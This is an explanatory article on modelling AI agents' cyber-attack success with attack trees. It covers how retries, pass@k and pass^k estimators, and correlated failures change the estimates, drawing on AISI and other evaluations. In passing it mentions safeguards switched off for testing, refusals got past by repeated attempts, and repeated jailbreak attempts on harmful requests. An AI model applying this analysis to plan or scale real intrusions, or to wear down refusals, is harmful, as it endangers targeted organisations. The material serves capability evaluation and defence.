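# Retries and repeated attempts in attack-tree estimates of AI cyber capability

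## Attack trees, success rates and the problem of repeated attempts

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attack on a system into smaller steps and shows how those steps combine. The root, at the top, is the attacker's goal. Subgoals sit below it, and the leaves at the bottom are basic attack steps, which the analyst does not break down further. Each node above the leaves is either an AND node, which succeeds only if all its children (the nodes directly beneath it) succeed, or an OR node, which succeeds if any one of its children does. An analyst who assigns numbers to the leaves can work upward to calculate a single figure for the whole attack, such as its cost or probability of success.

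Such a figure is useful to people who assess the risks of AI. Testers can measure how often an AI system completes a step of an intrusion in a laboratory, but they can't have it attack real organisations to see how often the whole attack works. They can instead use an attack tree to estimate the success rate of the whole attack from the rates for its steps. But an AI system that fails at a step can try again, often with little effort, so a success rate from single attempts does not show how likely the system is to complete the step eventually.

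### From the leaves to the root

The best-known account of the method is *Attack Trees* (1999), a magazine article by the security specialist Bruce Schneier. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the idea to work from 1991 that borrowed from the fault trees of safety engineering. Schneier's example is opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for it to be installed improperly, and these four alternatives sit under an OR node. Eavesdropping on the combination is an AND node, because the attacker has to be listening and the owner has to say the combination aloud.

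If each leaf has a cost, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, since the attacker needs only one of them, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. Schneier listed probability of success as another possible node value but gave no rule for combining probabilities.

Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* later gave the diagrams a formal meaning. In their account, the analyst first assigns a value to every leaf, then derives the value of each higher node from its children. They consider only the first step creative, because the kind of value usually determines the rules for calculating the higher nodes. The result therefore depends heavily on the leaf values, and if the analyst enters a number that measures the wrong thing, the calculation carries the error to the root without revealing it.

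Kordy and colleagues note that the simple upward calculation works for costs, time and required skill, but that for probability of success the analyst must either add assumptions, such as that all the leaves are mutually independent, or use a different method.

### An example with one attempt at each step

For example, an attacker who wants protected data on a network must enter the network, gain administrator rights and access the data. The attacker can enter by either of two routes, A1 or A2. The root of the attack tree is therefore an AND node with three children, and the child for entry is an OR node with two children.

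Each of the four basic attack steps has a per-attempt success rate p, the probability that one attempt at the step succeeds. The values here are invented. Route A1 has p = 0.3 and route A2 has p = 0.2. Gaining administrator rights has p = 0.4 once the attacker is inside, and reaching the data has p = 0.5 once the attacker holds those rights.

Probabilities multiply at the AND node. If entry succeeds in 30 of 100 cases and the attacker gains administrator rights in 40% of those, 12 cases remain. The attacker gets the data in half of these, or 6 cases. Two rules are common for the OR node. The maximum rule gives the node the probability of the branch most likely to succeed, here 0.3. Noisy-OR gives it 1 minus the product of the branches' failure probabilities, here 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. This assumes that the attacker tries every branch and that the branches fail independently.

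| Part of the tree | Maximum rule | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|
| Entry (A1 or A2) | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Administrator rights | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Access to the data | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Whole attack (root) | 0.06 | 0.088 |

Both columns use the same leaf values, but the second root value is almost 50% larger than the first because the two are different quantities. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) distinguishes between them. Taking the maximum at OR nodes and multiplying at AND nodes gives the probability of the single most likely attack, while the total attack probability also counts cases where another combination of steps succeeds. Which one fits a given attacker depends on whether that attacker would try both routes.

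Costs also depend on how one reads the tree. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) describes an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then a locked door. A forged badge costs $100 and can open either. The intruder could instead distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80. If one badge works for both barriers, the cheapest attack is to forge it, for $100. If each barrier requires a new badge, the cheapest attack is to distract the guard and follow the employee, for $110. The diagram is the same in both cases because it doesn't specify whether a step, once done, has to be done again.

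### The rule that each step gets one attempt

So far every step has had exactly one attempt, and much of the literature makes this a condition of the model. The probabilistic model in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) specifies that "Each BAS can only be attempted once", where BAS stands for basic attack step. Each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. The attacker attempts all the chosen steps simultaneously and pays for them in advance, whether or not they succeed.

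They write that independence is the standard assumption in the field and that the other conditions give the most straightforward setting. They don't claim that attackers behave this way. They mention an attacker who takes the steps one by one and reallocates the remaining budget after each success or failure, but they leave that case to future work because it makes the models more complicated.

Some formalisms let a step occur more than once. Mauw and Oostdijk define an attack as a collection in which the same component can appear several times, but the repetition means the attack requires that component several times, as when the attacker must forge two badges. In a retry, the attacker needs the step to succeed only once and repeats it because an earlier attempt failed. A few game-theoretic models of attack trees allow retries in this sense, some without limit.

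An analyst can also represent a retry in the single-attempt model by drawing the same step twice under an OR node. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga give an example of an OR node with two leaves, each of which costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5. An attacker who tries one leaf reaches the node with probability 0.5 at a cost of 1, and an attacker who tries both reaches it with probability 0.75 at a cost of 2. The arithmetic would be the same if the leaves were two attempts at one step, but the assumption that they succeed independently would be less believable. Two different routes into a network may well fail for unrelated reasons, whereas two attempts at the same route often won't, since a target that lacks the necessary weakness on the first attempt probably still lacks it on the second.

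### Why the rule is a poor fit for AI agents

Assuming a single attempt is a tolerable simplification for many attacks by people. The owner of the safe who refuses a bribe is then on guard, and a team of intruders that fails at a step must work more hours to try again. These obstacles are much smaller for an AI agent, meaning a language model that issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Its further attempts use computation instead of human working hours, and the price of that computation is public.

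The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published several such prices. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that, according to AISI, a longer test of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, roughly $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures need a success rate beside them, because a model with a low price per run can still be expensive per success if it rarely succeeds.

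Irregular measures cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose that one run at the example attack costs $10 and succeeds with probability 0.06, the value under the maximum rule. A single run will probably fail, but over many runs the attacker spends about $167 per success. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that because attackers can make attempts on a massive scale, even low per-attempt success rates remain economically viable, and more so as computation gets cheaper. This argument assumes that computation is the attacker's only loss from a failed attempt.

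Time is also less of a constraint, because an operator with enough computing capacity can run many copies of an agent at once. A hundred runs at $10 each cost $1,000 whether they run in sequence or in parallel, but in parallel they take only as long as the slowest run.

Harder targets cost more to attack, but still not much compared with skilled labour. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reported AISI's results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, with a median cost of $168 and time of 15.4 hours. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, at $429 and 42.6 hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an outsider using the commercial versions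 might meet refusals that the testers did not.

Retries would have changed little in these results, because a model that always succeeds doesn't need them and one that always fails may lack something that more attempts won't supply. They matter more when a model succeeds only some of the time, as has happened in many tests. AISI found that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second in 3 of 10, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10.

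### What an analyst has to settle

Anyone putting results like these into an attack tree has to decide what number to enter at each leaf, how the nodes should combine numbers that already include retries, and what stops an attacker from retrying indefinitely.

A leaf value depends on what counts as an attempt, which can be one action, one try at a step, one full run of an agent or a whole campaign. AISI's 6 out of 10 is for full runs at a chain of 32 steps, so it is an estimate for the root of a tree and would be wrong for a leaf. A full run also includes retries. On Zero Energy, the agents formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools during what was recorded as one attempt.

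The token budget limits how much a model can retry within a run. In AISI's work with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. A report could give either 5% or 30% as that model's success rate.

Reports also count successes in different ways. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives an average success rate of 59% on one set of tests, and for another set states that the model solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. The second count is close to pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It gives little information about how often a single attempt succeeds, because a model gets full credit for a challenge whether it needed one try or ten.

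When the leaf estimates include retries, the usual rules for AND and OR nodes can give wrong results. Suppose a tester asks an agent to get into the network by any means, and the agent tries route A2 whenever A1 fails. The measured success rate already covers both routes, so it belongs at the OR node. An analyst who enters it for A1 and then applies noisy-OR with A2 counts the second route twice. A limit on total attempts causes a similar problem. Estimates that allow ten attempts at each of the four steps allow forty in total, so they are wrong for an attacker who can make only ten.

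At the AND node, the effect of a failure depends on how much progress the attacker loses. An attacker who has gained administrator rights but fails to reach the data may be able to retry that last step from the same position. This is a step-level retry, which keeps the progress made so far. If the failure throws the attacker out of the network, the only option is a whole-chain restart, a new attempt at the entire attack from the first step. The chance of eventual success differs between the two cases, even though the leaf has the same value of 0.5 in both.

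If attempts were free, independent and unlimited, any step with a success rate above zero would eventually succeed. The probabilities at every leaf in the example and at the root would approach 1, under either rule and for any nonzero starting values, so the tree would no longer distinguish a weak network from a strong one. Real attackers run out of money or time, keep meeting the same obstacle, or set off an alarm that ends the attack.

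Current tests provide the least evidence about the effects of detection. AISI says its ranges, the simulated networks on which it runs these attacks, lack active defenders and any penalty for triggering alerts. Zero Energy did have automated protection on its machines, but it had no security operations centre and no people or AI responding to incidents. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that a model could evade a capable security team. When a failed attempt triggers an alert on such ranges, the agent has used some tokens but can try again, whereas a competent team monitoring a network might block every later attempt.

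## From one attempt to many at a single step

Suppose an attacker makes k attempts at one basic attack step and needs only one to succeed. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker completes the step unless every attempt fails, so the repeated-trial formula gives the probability of success as 1 − (1 − p)^k.

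Applied to the four steps of the example attack, it gives these values:

| Step | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry by route A1 | 0.30 | 0.657 | 0.972 |
| Entry by route A2 | 0.20 | 0.488 | 0.893 |
| Administrator rights | 0.40 | 0.784 | 0.994 |
| Access to the data | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.999 |

Each further attempt adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. On route A1, the first attempt adds 0.3 to the probability of success, the second 0.21 and the third 0.147. Retries therefore raise the probability by the largest factor at the hardest steps. Ten attempts at a step with p = 0.001 raise it almost tenfold, to just under 0.01, while ten attempts at the data step only double it.

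### Conditions for using the formula

The formula is correct if p is the same for every attempt, the attempts are independent, a failed attempt leaves nothing behind that affects the next one, the attacker can recognise a success, and no failure leads the defender to end the attack.

The calculation is easy to adapt when p varies between attempts, if the analyst knows how it changes. Three independent attempts with success rates of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 all fail with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.496. Dropping the assumption of independence is much harder, because the analyst then needs the second attempt's failure rate among the cases where the first attempt failed, and tests of single attempts don't measure that.

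Failed attempts can also change the target. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where to find some code. It gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account name back, so a second attempt would have begun in a different environment. Testers can rebuild a simulated network before every run, but an attacker can't do that with a real one. A failed attempt may also help the attacker, for example if the agent has learned which approach not to repeat. In that case p rises, and the formula gives too low a value.

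### Estimating success in k attempts from test runs

An analyst doesn't know p and must estimate pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from a limited number of test runs. Kulal and colleagues used pass@k in 2019 to test systems that translate pseudocode into working code. They generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests. A result based on only k programs per problem can vary a lot by chance.

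Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the estimator that most testers now use. The tester makes n runs, where n is at least k, and counts the c runs that succeed. The estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only failures.

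Suppose a tester runs an agent ten times on route A1 and the agent succeeds three times. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs, and 35 of these groups contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 35/120 = 0.708. Putting the observed success rate of 0.3 into the repeated-trial formula gives 0.657. This is equivalent to drawing three runs from the ten and putting each back before the next draw, so the same failure can count more than once.

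The estimate of 0.708 is preferable because the tester doesn't know the true success rate. The figure 0.657 is exactly right if that rate is 0.3, but even then ten runs produce exactly three successes only about 27% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible results equals the true value, which is 0.657 in this case. If the tester instead puts each observed rate into the repeated-trial formula, the average is only 0.614.

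The shortfall follows from Jensen's inequality, which concerns convex functions, those whose graphs curve upward. It states that the average of such a function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. The probability that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of p when k is 2 or more. Write p̂ for the observed rate c/n, which equals p on average. Then

average of (1 − p̂)^k ≥ (1 − p)^k.

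The observed rate therefore gives, on average, too high a probability that every attempt fails and too low a probability that at least one succeeds. For example, suppose the true rate is 0.3 and the observed rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. The estimated probability that three attempts all fail is then either 0.512 or 0.216, which average 0.364, while the true value is 0.343.

Chen and colleagues found that this gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k, so a model can appear to improve merely because someone ran it more often. For a leaf of an attack tree, though, the bias is usually a smaller problem than the shortage of data. Three successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval for p of about 0.07 to 0.65. The corresponding range for pass@3 is 0.19 to 0.96, which is much wider than the difference between 0.657 and 0.708.

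The value of p also depends on how the tester sets up the model. One such setting is temperature, which controls how much a model's outputs vary. In the same study, a small version of OpenAI's programming model Codex did best at a temperature of 0.2 when given one attempt and at 0.8 when given 100. A tester who tunes an agent for single attempts may therefore measure a different p from the one that matters for an attacker who plans 100.

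The estimator also can't go beyond k = n. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that when success rates vary between tasks, n runs per task generally determine pass@k only up to k = n, however many tasks the tester adds. They used public data with 10,000 runs per problem to calculate what a tester could have concluded from 16 runs per problem. The highest and lowest possible values for the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail differed by a factor of 1.5 for one set of problems and by a factor of more than 2,600 for another. An analyst who extrapolates from ten runs to a thousand attempts relies on an assumption about p that the ten runs can't confirm.

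### Steps that must succeed every time

Some steps require several successes, as when an attacker needs access to every one of k hosts (computers on the network). If a single attempt at each host succeeds independently with probability p, the step succeeds with probability p^k. With p = 0.5 and three hosts, this is 0.125, compared with 0.875 for at least one success in three attempts at one host. If the attacker can make three attempts at each of the three hosts, the probability rises to 0.875³, or about 0.67.

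Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) named this measure pass^k in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents. It is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, and they used it to measure how consistently an agent handles the same request. Their estimator is C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes. With three successes in ten runs, only one of the 120 possible groups of three qualifies, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.008. Cubing the observed success rate instead gives 0.027. Raising the observed rate to the power k overestimates pass^k on average, the opposite bias from before, because p^k is convex, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

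In the retail part of τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts and in all eight attempts at a task (pass^8) about 25% of the time. If the attempts were independent and each had a 61% chance of success, all eight would succeed only about 2% of the time. Much of the gap could arise because some tasks are easier than others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, recommends investigating such large gaps before treating repeated runs as independent.

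An analyst who chooses the wrong measure can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success by a large factor. An agent with a low pass^k is unlikely to succeed if the attacker needs every host, but it may be almost certain to succeed if one host is enough.

### When no run succeeds

If none of ten runs succeeds, the estimate of pass@k is 0 for every k up to 10. Milletarì and Kundu point out that this doesn't mean the true success rate is zero. The standard error, the usual measure of an estimate's precision, is also zero if the tester calculates it from the observed rate, so the estimate could look exact after only ten runs.

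An upper bound on p is more useful. The one-sided 95% bound is the value of p at which ten failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives p of about 0.26. Ten failures in testing are therefore consistent with a success rate that would give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success in ten further attempts.

More failed runs lower the upper bound on p, but an attacker whose success rate equals the bound still has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the same number of attempts. After 100 failures, for example, the bound is about 0.03. The rule of three, a common shortcut, puts the bound after n failures at roughly 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a tester needs 299 trials with no events to rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence.

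Ruling out success over a series of attempts takes many more runs than ruling it out for a single attempt. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is below 5%, a tester has to show that p is below about 0.005, which takes 585 runs with no successes. At $10 a run, the average price in AISI's tests with Irregular, this would cost $5,850 for one step against one target.

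When a task has several steps, what a record of failures shows depends on how much progress the attacker loses with each failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four milestones in sequence. The tested agent tries each milestone ten times, starting from a prepared position just before it, and fails every time. The testers want to state with 97.5% confidence that an attacker has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the record supports that statement for at least 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the attacker keeps all progress, the record supports it for only 10. Both results assume that an attacker is never more likely to pass a milestone than the tested agent was, whatever has happened before, which the test can't check.

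### Which attempts to count

In all these calculations, k must count the same kind of attempt that p refers to, whether that is an action, a try at a step, a full run or a campaign of many runs. A run ends when the agent reaches its goal, gives up or hits a limit on steps or tokens. Until then, the agent can respond to a failed action by trying something else.

*PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can break into simulated systems. It allows at most five runs per challenge, with up to 80 actions per run on the simplest challenges and 150 on the rest. Within a run, the agent sees the result of every action, including failures, and uses it to choose the next. An agent that fails a simple challenge may therefore have taken 400 actions, but k is 5 because only the runs are independent fresh starts.

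Counting the retries within a run twice inflates the estimate. Suppose one try at route A1 succeeds with probability 0.3, and the agent has time for three independent tries in a run. Testers who measure complete runs will find a success rate of about 0.657. An analyst who knows that the attacker gets three tries might put 0.657 into the formula with k = 3, which gives 0.960. But that is the probability of success in nine tries, so it applies to an attacker who makes three full runs, not a single run.

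The same problem arises with token budgets, where the retries are harder to see. In AISI's example of 5% success at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, the 30% already includes any retries the extra tokens allowed. An analyst also can't derive the larger figure from the smaller one. Fifty million tokens is enough for 25 runs of 2 million each, and under the repeated-trial formula, 25 independent runs with a 5% chance each have a 72% chance of at least one success. One long run differs from 25 short ones because the agent can build on what it has found, but it can also use up most of the budget on an early mistake. The 5% could also be an average over tasks of very different difficulty, in which case the formula would be wrong even for the short runs.

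Attempts at steps are also easy to confuse with attempts at the whole attack. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, a trial of the whole attack that fails at the third milestone has used three attempts. In the example attack, with route A1 as the only way in, the attacker tries to enter in every trial, tries to gain administrator rights in 30% of trials and tries to reach the data in 12%, which averages 1.42 attempts per trial. So 100 attempts make up only about 70 trials, and an analyst who put k = 100 into the formula for the whole attack would overestimate the chance of success.

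### Knowing which attempt worked

Pass@k counts a set of k attempts as a success if any one of them works, even if nobody could tell which. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the answers to the tests pick the best of k samples. In their results, most of the gain from extra attempts depended on being able to check them. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of their programming problems with one program each. With 100 programs per problem, it solved 77.5% when they used the unit tests to pick out a correct one, and 44.5% when they instead took the program to which the model assigned the highest probability.

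Attackers can tell whether many intrusion steps have worked, since an attacker who has gained access to a machine can use it. In PACEbench, Liu and colleagues confirm success by hiding a unique string of text, called a flag, where only a successful agent can get it. This also prevents an agent from scoring by falsely claiming success. Real targets contain no flags, and an attacker may not learn until much later that a stolen file is out of date or a decoy. If the attacker can use only one of k results and has no way to compare them, choosing at random gives a success rate of p, the same as a single attempt.

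An agent that can only partly recognise success falls in between. Suppose that it makes up to three attempts at route A1 and stops at the first apparent success, but mistakes one failure in five for a success. It tries again only if an attempt fails and it notices, which has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 each time. Its chance of real success is 0.3 × (1 + 0.56 + 0.56²) = 0.562, compared with 0.657 if it noticed every failure. For a step like this, pass@k is an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success, so the analyst has to enter a lower number in the tree.

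### Scoring rules in cyber tests

PACEbench uses pass@5, which counts a challenge as solved if the agent obtains the flag in any of up to five runs. In the original tests, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 7 of the 17 challenges that involved a single vulnerability on one machine. If every challenge had received all five runs, that score would be consistent with anywhere from 7 to 35 successful runs out of 85, a per-run success rate of between 8% and 41%.

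The result for one challenge is even less precise. By the same kind of 95% bound as before, p could be as high as 0.45 for an unsolved challenge and as low as 0.01 for a solved one. The overall PACEbench score is no better as a leaf value, because it is a weighted sum over four types of challenge, not the probability of any event.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to models available by January 2026, which are now well behind the best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, 0.335. The paper reports that no model solved any of the three challenges with an active web firewall, but its results table lists three models with a score of 0.333 on them, which would mean each solved one. Under pass@5, a single successful run is enough to raise a model's score on these challenges from 0 to 0.333.

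AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* instead reports each model's average success rate on 70 narrow tasks, which test particular skills such as web exploitation or cryptography. Each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A model that succeeded once in five attempts at every task would score 20% under AISI's rule and 100% under PACEbench's. Only the 20% can serve as p in the repeated-trial formula, provided that an attempt means a run of up to 2.5 million tokens and that the tasks are similar enough for an average to describe them.

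Even an average success rate depends on which runs are counted. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals with a small number of repeat attempts. That makes sense for measuring ability, but an analyst who wants the success rate of an attacker's first request would have to count the refusals as failures.

AI developers also count repeated attempts differently in their reports. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares results at or near zero from several companies. Anthropic used pass@30. Google counted a challenge as solved if Gemini succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge's complexity, while OpenAI's result came from repeated runs at one task. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 23% chance of solving a challenge in 5 attempts and a 79% chance in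 30, so these results can't be compared without knowing the number of attempts. If a report gives 0% without stating the number of runs or how it rounded, the reader can't be sure that every run failed.

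## When repeated attempts fail together

Suppose that 60% of the networks an attacker might choose have the weakness that route A1 relies on, and that an agent gets in on half of its attempts where the weakness exists. A single attempt at a randomly chosen network then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the value used for A1 so far. For ten attempts at the same network, the repeated-trial formula gives 0.972. The true probability is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^10), slightly less than 0.6, because every attempt fails on the other 40% of networks.

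The missing weakness is a shared cause of failure, a fact about the target or the model that makes all attempts fail together. Anyone who knew whether a given network had the weakness could treat the attempts as independent. An analyst usually doesn't know, so each failure is evidence that the weakness is absent. After one failed attempt, the probability that the weakness exists drops from 0.6 to 0.43, and the probability that the next attempt succeeds drops from 0.3 to 0.21, whereas the formula keeps it at 0.3.

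### Why one failure often predicts another

The most obvious reason repeated attempts fail together is the state of the target. If its owner has installed the relevant patch, every attempt that depends on the unpatched version fails. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, observes that large automated attacks on a given target, such as those by worms and botnets, typically all fail or all succeed, because they repeat one technique and a defence that stops it once will stop it every time. Lohn expects that AI could make attempts more varied and therefore closer to independent. How much closer depends on the model as well as the target, and has to be measured.

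Repeated attempts may all fail because the model lacks an idea that the step requires. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved some of the challenges in the three lower difficulty tiers but none in the top tier, Elite. More runs might eventually succeed there, but the tests give no positive success rate to put in the formula.

Even when a model can come up with the right idea, its copies may keep making the same mistake. They share the same training and usually the same instructions, so they differ mainly through the randomness in how they generate text. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, using an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model now far behind the best. They tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles where the solver must find a hidden flag.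 The agent often got stuck repeating the same command, and giving it more rounds didn't reliably get it out.

Wei and colleagues also trained the model on records of 33 of its own successful runs. After five passes, it did better on new challenges at every number of attempts they tried. After ten passes, it succeeded more often on single attempts at the challenges used for training, but its solutions had become less diverse and its pass@k for larger k was lower. The same change to a model can therefore raise p and lower pass@k for larger k.

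### Three cases with the same average

The size of the error depends on how much p varies across targets. Three example populations each have an average success rate of 0.3 for a single attempt. In the first, p is 0.3 for every target. In the second, p follows a beta distribution. In the third, p is 1 for 30% of targets and 0 for the rest.

A beta distribution describes a quantity between 0 and 1 using two parameters, α and β. Its density at p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1), and its mean is α/(α + β), so Beta(0.3, 0.7) has a mean of 0.3. Because both of these parameters are below 1, the density is highest near 0 and 1. If p is the agent's chance of success on a given target, this means the agent almost always fails on many targets and almost always succeeds on a smaller group.

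To find pass@k, start with the first attempt, which fails with probability β/(α + β). Hard targets are more common among those that survive it than they were at the start. To be exact, the density at each p shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, the chance that a target with that success rate survives. This adds one to the exponent of (1 − p), so the surviving targets follow Beta(α, β + 1), and the second attempt fails with probability (β + 1)/(α + β + 1). After j failures, the next attempt fails with probability (β + j)/(α + β + j). The probability that all k attempts fail is the product of these terms for j from 0 to k − 1:

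β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1).

With Beta(0.3, 0.7), α + β is 1, so the ten factors for k = 10 are 0.7/1, 1.7/2, 2.7/3 and so on up to 9.7/10. Their product is 0.382, which makes pass@10 about 0.62. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) gives the same result in the compact form 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), where B is the beta function, but the product makes it easier to see why each further attempt helps less. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.15, and if that fails too, the third succeeds with probability 0.1. After nine failures, the tenth attempt succeeds with probability 0.03.

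| How p varies between targets | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.97 | above 0.999 |
| Beta(0.3, 0.7) | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 1 for 30% of targets, 0 for the rest | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If p doesn't change from one attempt to the next, the first and last rows are also the upper and lower limits on pass@k. By Jensen's inequality, any variation in p between targets lowers pass@k below the value in the first row, and pass@k can't fall below the chance of success on the first attempt. An analyst who knows only that p averages 0.3 can therefore conclude only that pass@10 is between 0.30 and 0.97.

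A milder spread lowers pass@10 much less. Beta(3, 7) also has a mean of 0.3, but most of its values lie fairly close to that mean, and it gives a pass@10 of 0.91. Pass@10 falls much further when a large group of targets has p near zero.

### How success grows over a whole test suite

Test suites behave like populations of targets, because some tasks are much harder than others. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) used beta distributions of failure probabilities to reproduce the pass@k curves of several language models. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) then explained why the average success rate over many tasks improves much more slowly than the success rate on a single task. If attempts at a task are independent, the chance that all of them fail shrinks exponentially, by the same factor with every attempt. Earlier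 experiments had found that the average over many tasks instead follows a power law, in which the shortfall from 100% success after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined data on 128 mathematics problems and on 159 harmful requests that testers had repeatedly tried to get AI models to answer. For each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, k. The power law came from averaging across tasks, because as k grows, the easy tasks are soon finished and the average depends increasingly on a few tasks with tiny success rates. The researchers prove that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b if the density of success rates p near zero behaves like p^(b − 1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions.

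Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was the one model in Schaeffer and colleagues' data that did not fit the power law. Its results improved faster than any power law would allow, which they trace to the absence of very hard cases. Testers had eventually got the model to comply with every request.

For a beta distribution, the exponent is α. With Beta(0.3, 0.7), a tenfold increase in attempts only about halves the chance of total failure, from 0.38 at 10 attempts to 0.19 at 100 and 0.10 at 1,000. If p were 0.3 everywhere, two more attempts would be enough to halve that chance. At $10 per attempt, an attacker who wants a 97% chance of success would need $100 in the first case of the table and roughly $500,000 in the second.

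Wei and colleagues ran their agent 12 times on each challenge in three collections of security tasks and calculated pass@k for k from 1 to 10. Success rose substantially on all three, but each extra attempt added less than the last. The repeated-trial formula produces diminishing returns even when every attempt is independent, so this pattern alone doesn't reveal shared failures. Shared failures would make the curve flatten earlier than the formula predicts, and a tester needs the results for each task to check this.

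### Estimating pass@k from a suite

To fix this, the tester estimates pass@k for each task and then averages those estimates, instead of averaging the success rates and then applying the formula.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks ten times each and succeeds in 30 of the 100 runs. It solves two tasks in every run, two tasks in four runs each and one task in two runs, and never solves the other five. Chen and colleagues' estimator gives a pass@3 of 1 for each of the first two tasks, 0.83 for each of the next two, 0.53 for the fifth and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.42, but putting the overall success rate of 0.3 into the repeated-trial formula gives 0.66. For k = 10, the correct value is 0.5, because the agent solved half the tasks at least once, while the formula gives 0.97.

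Splitting a suite into groups of similar difficulty partly corrects the overestimate. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of attempts at Easy challenges, 30% at Medium, 39% at Hard and none at Elite. If the four tiers count equally, the average is 33%, and the formula gives a 0.98 chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Applying the formula to each tier and then averaging the results gives 0.74. This is probably still too high because challenges within a tier also differ in difficulty, although the true success rate at Elite could be slightly above zero, which would raise the estimate.

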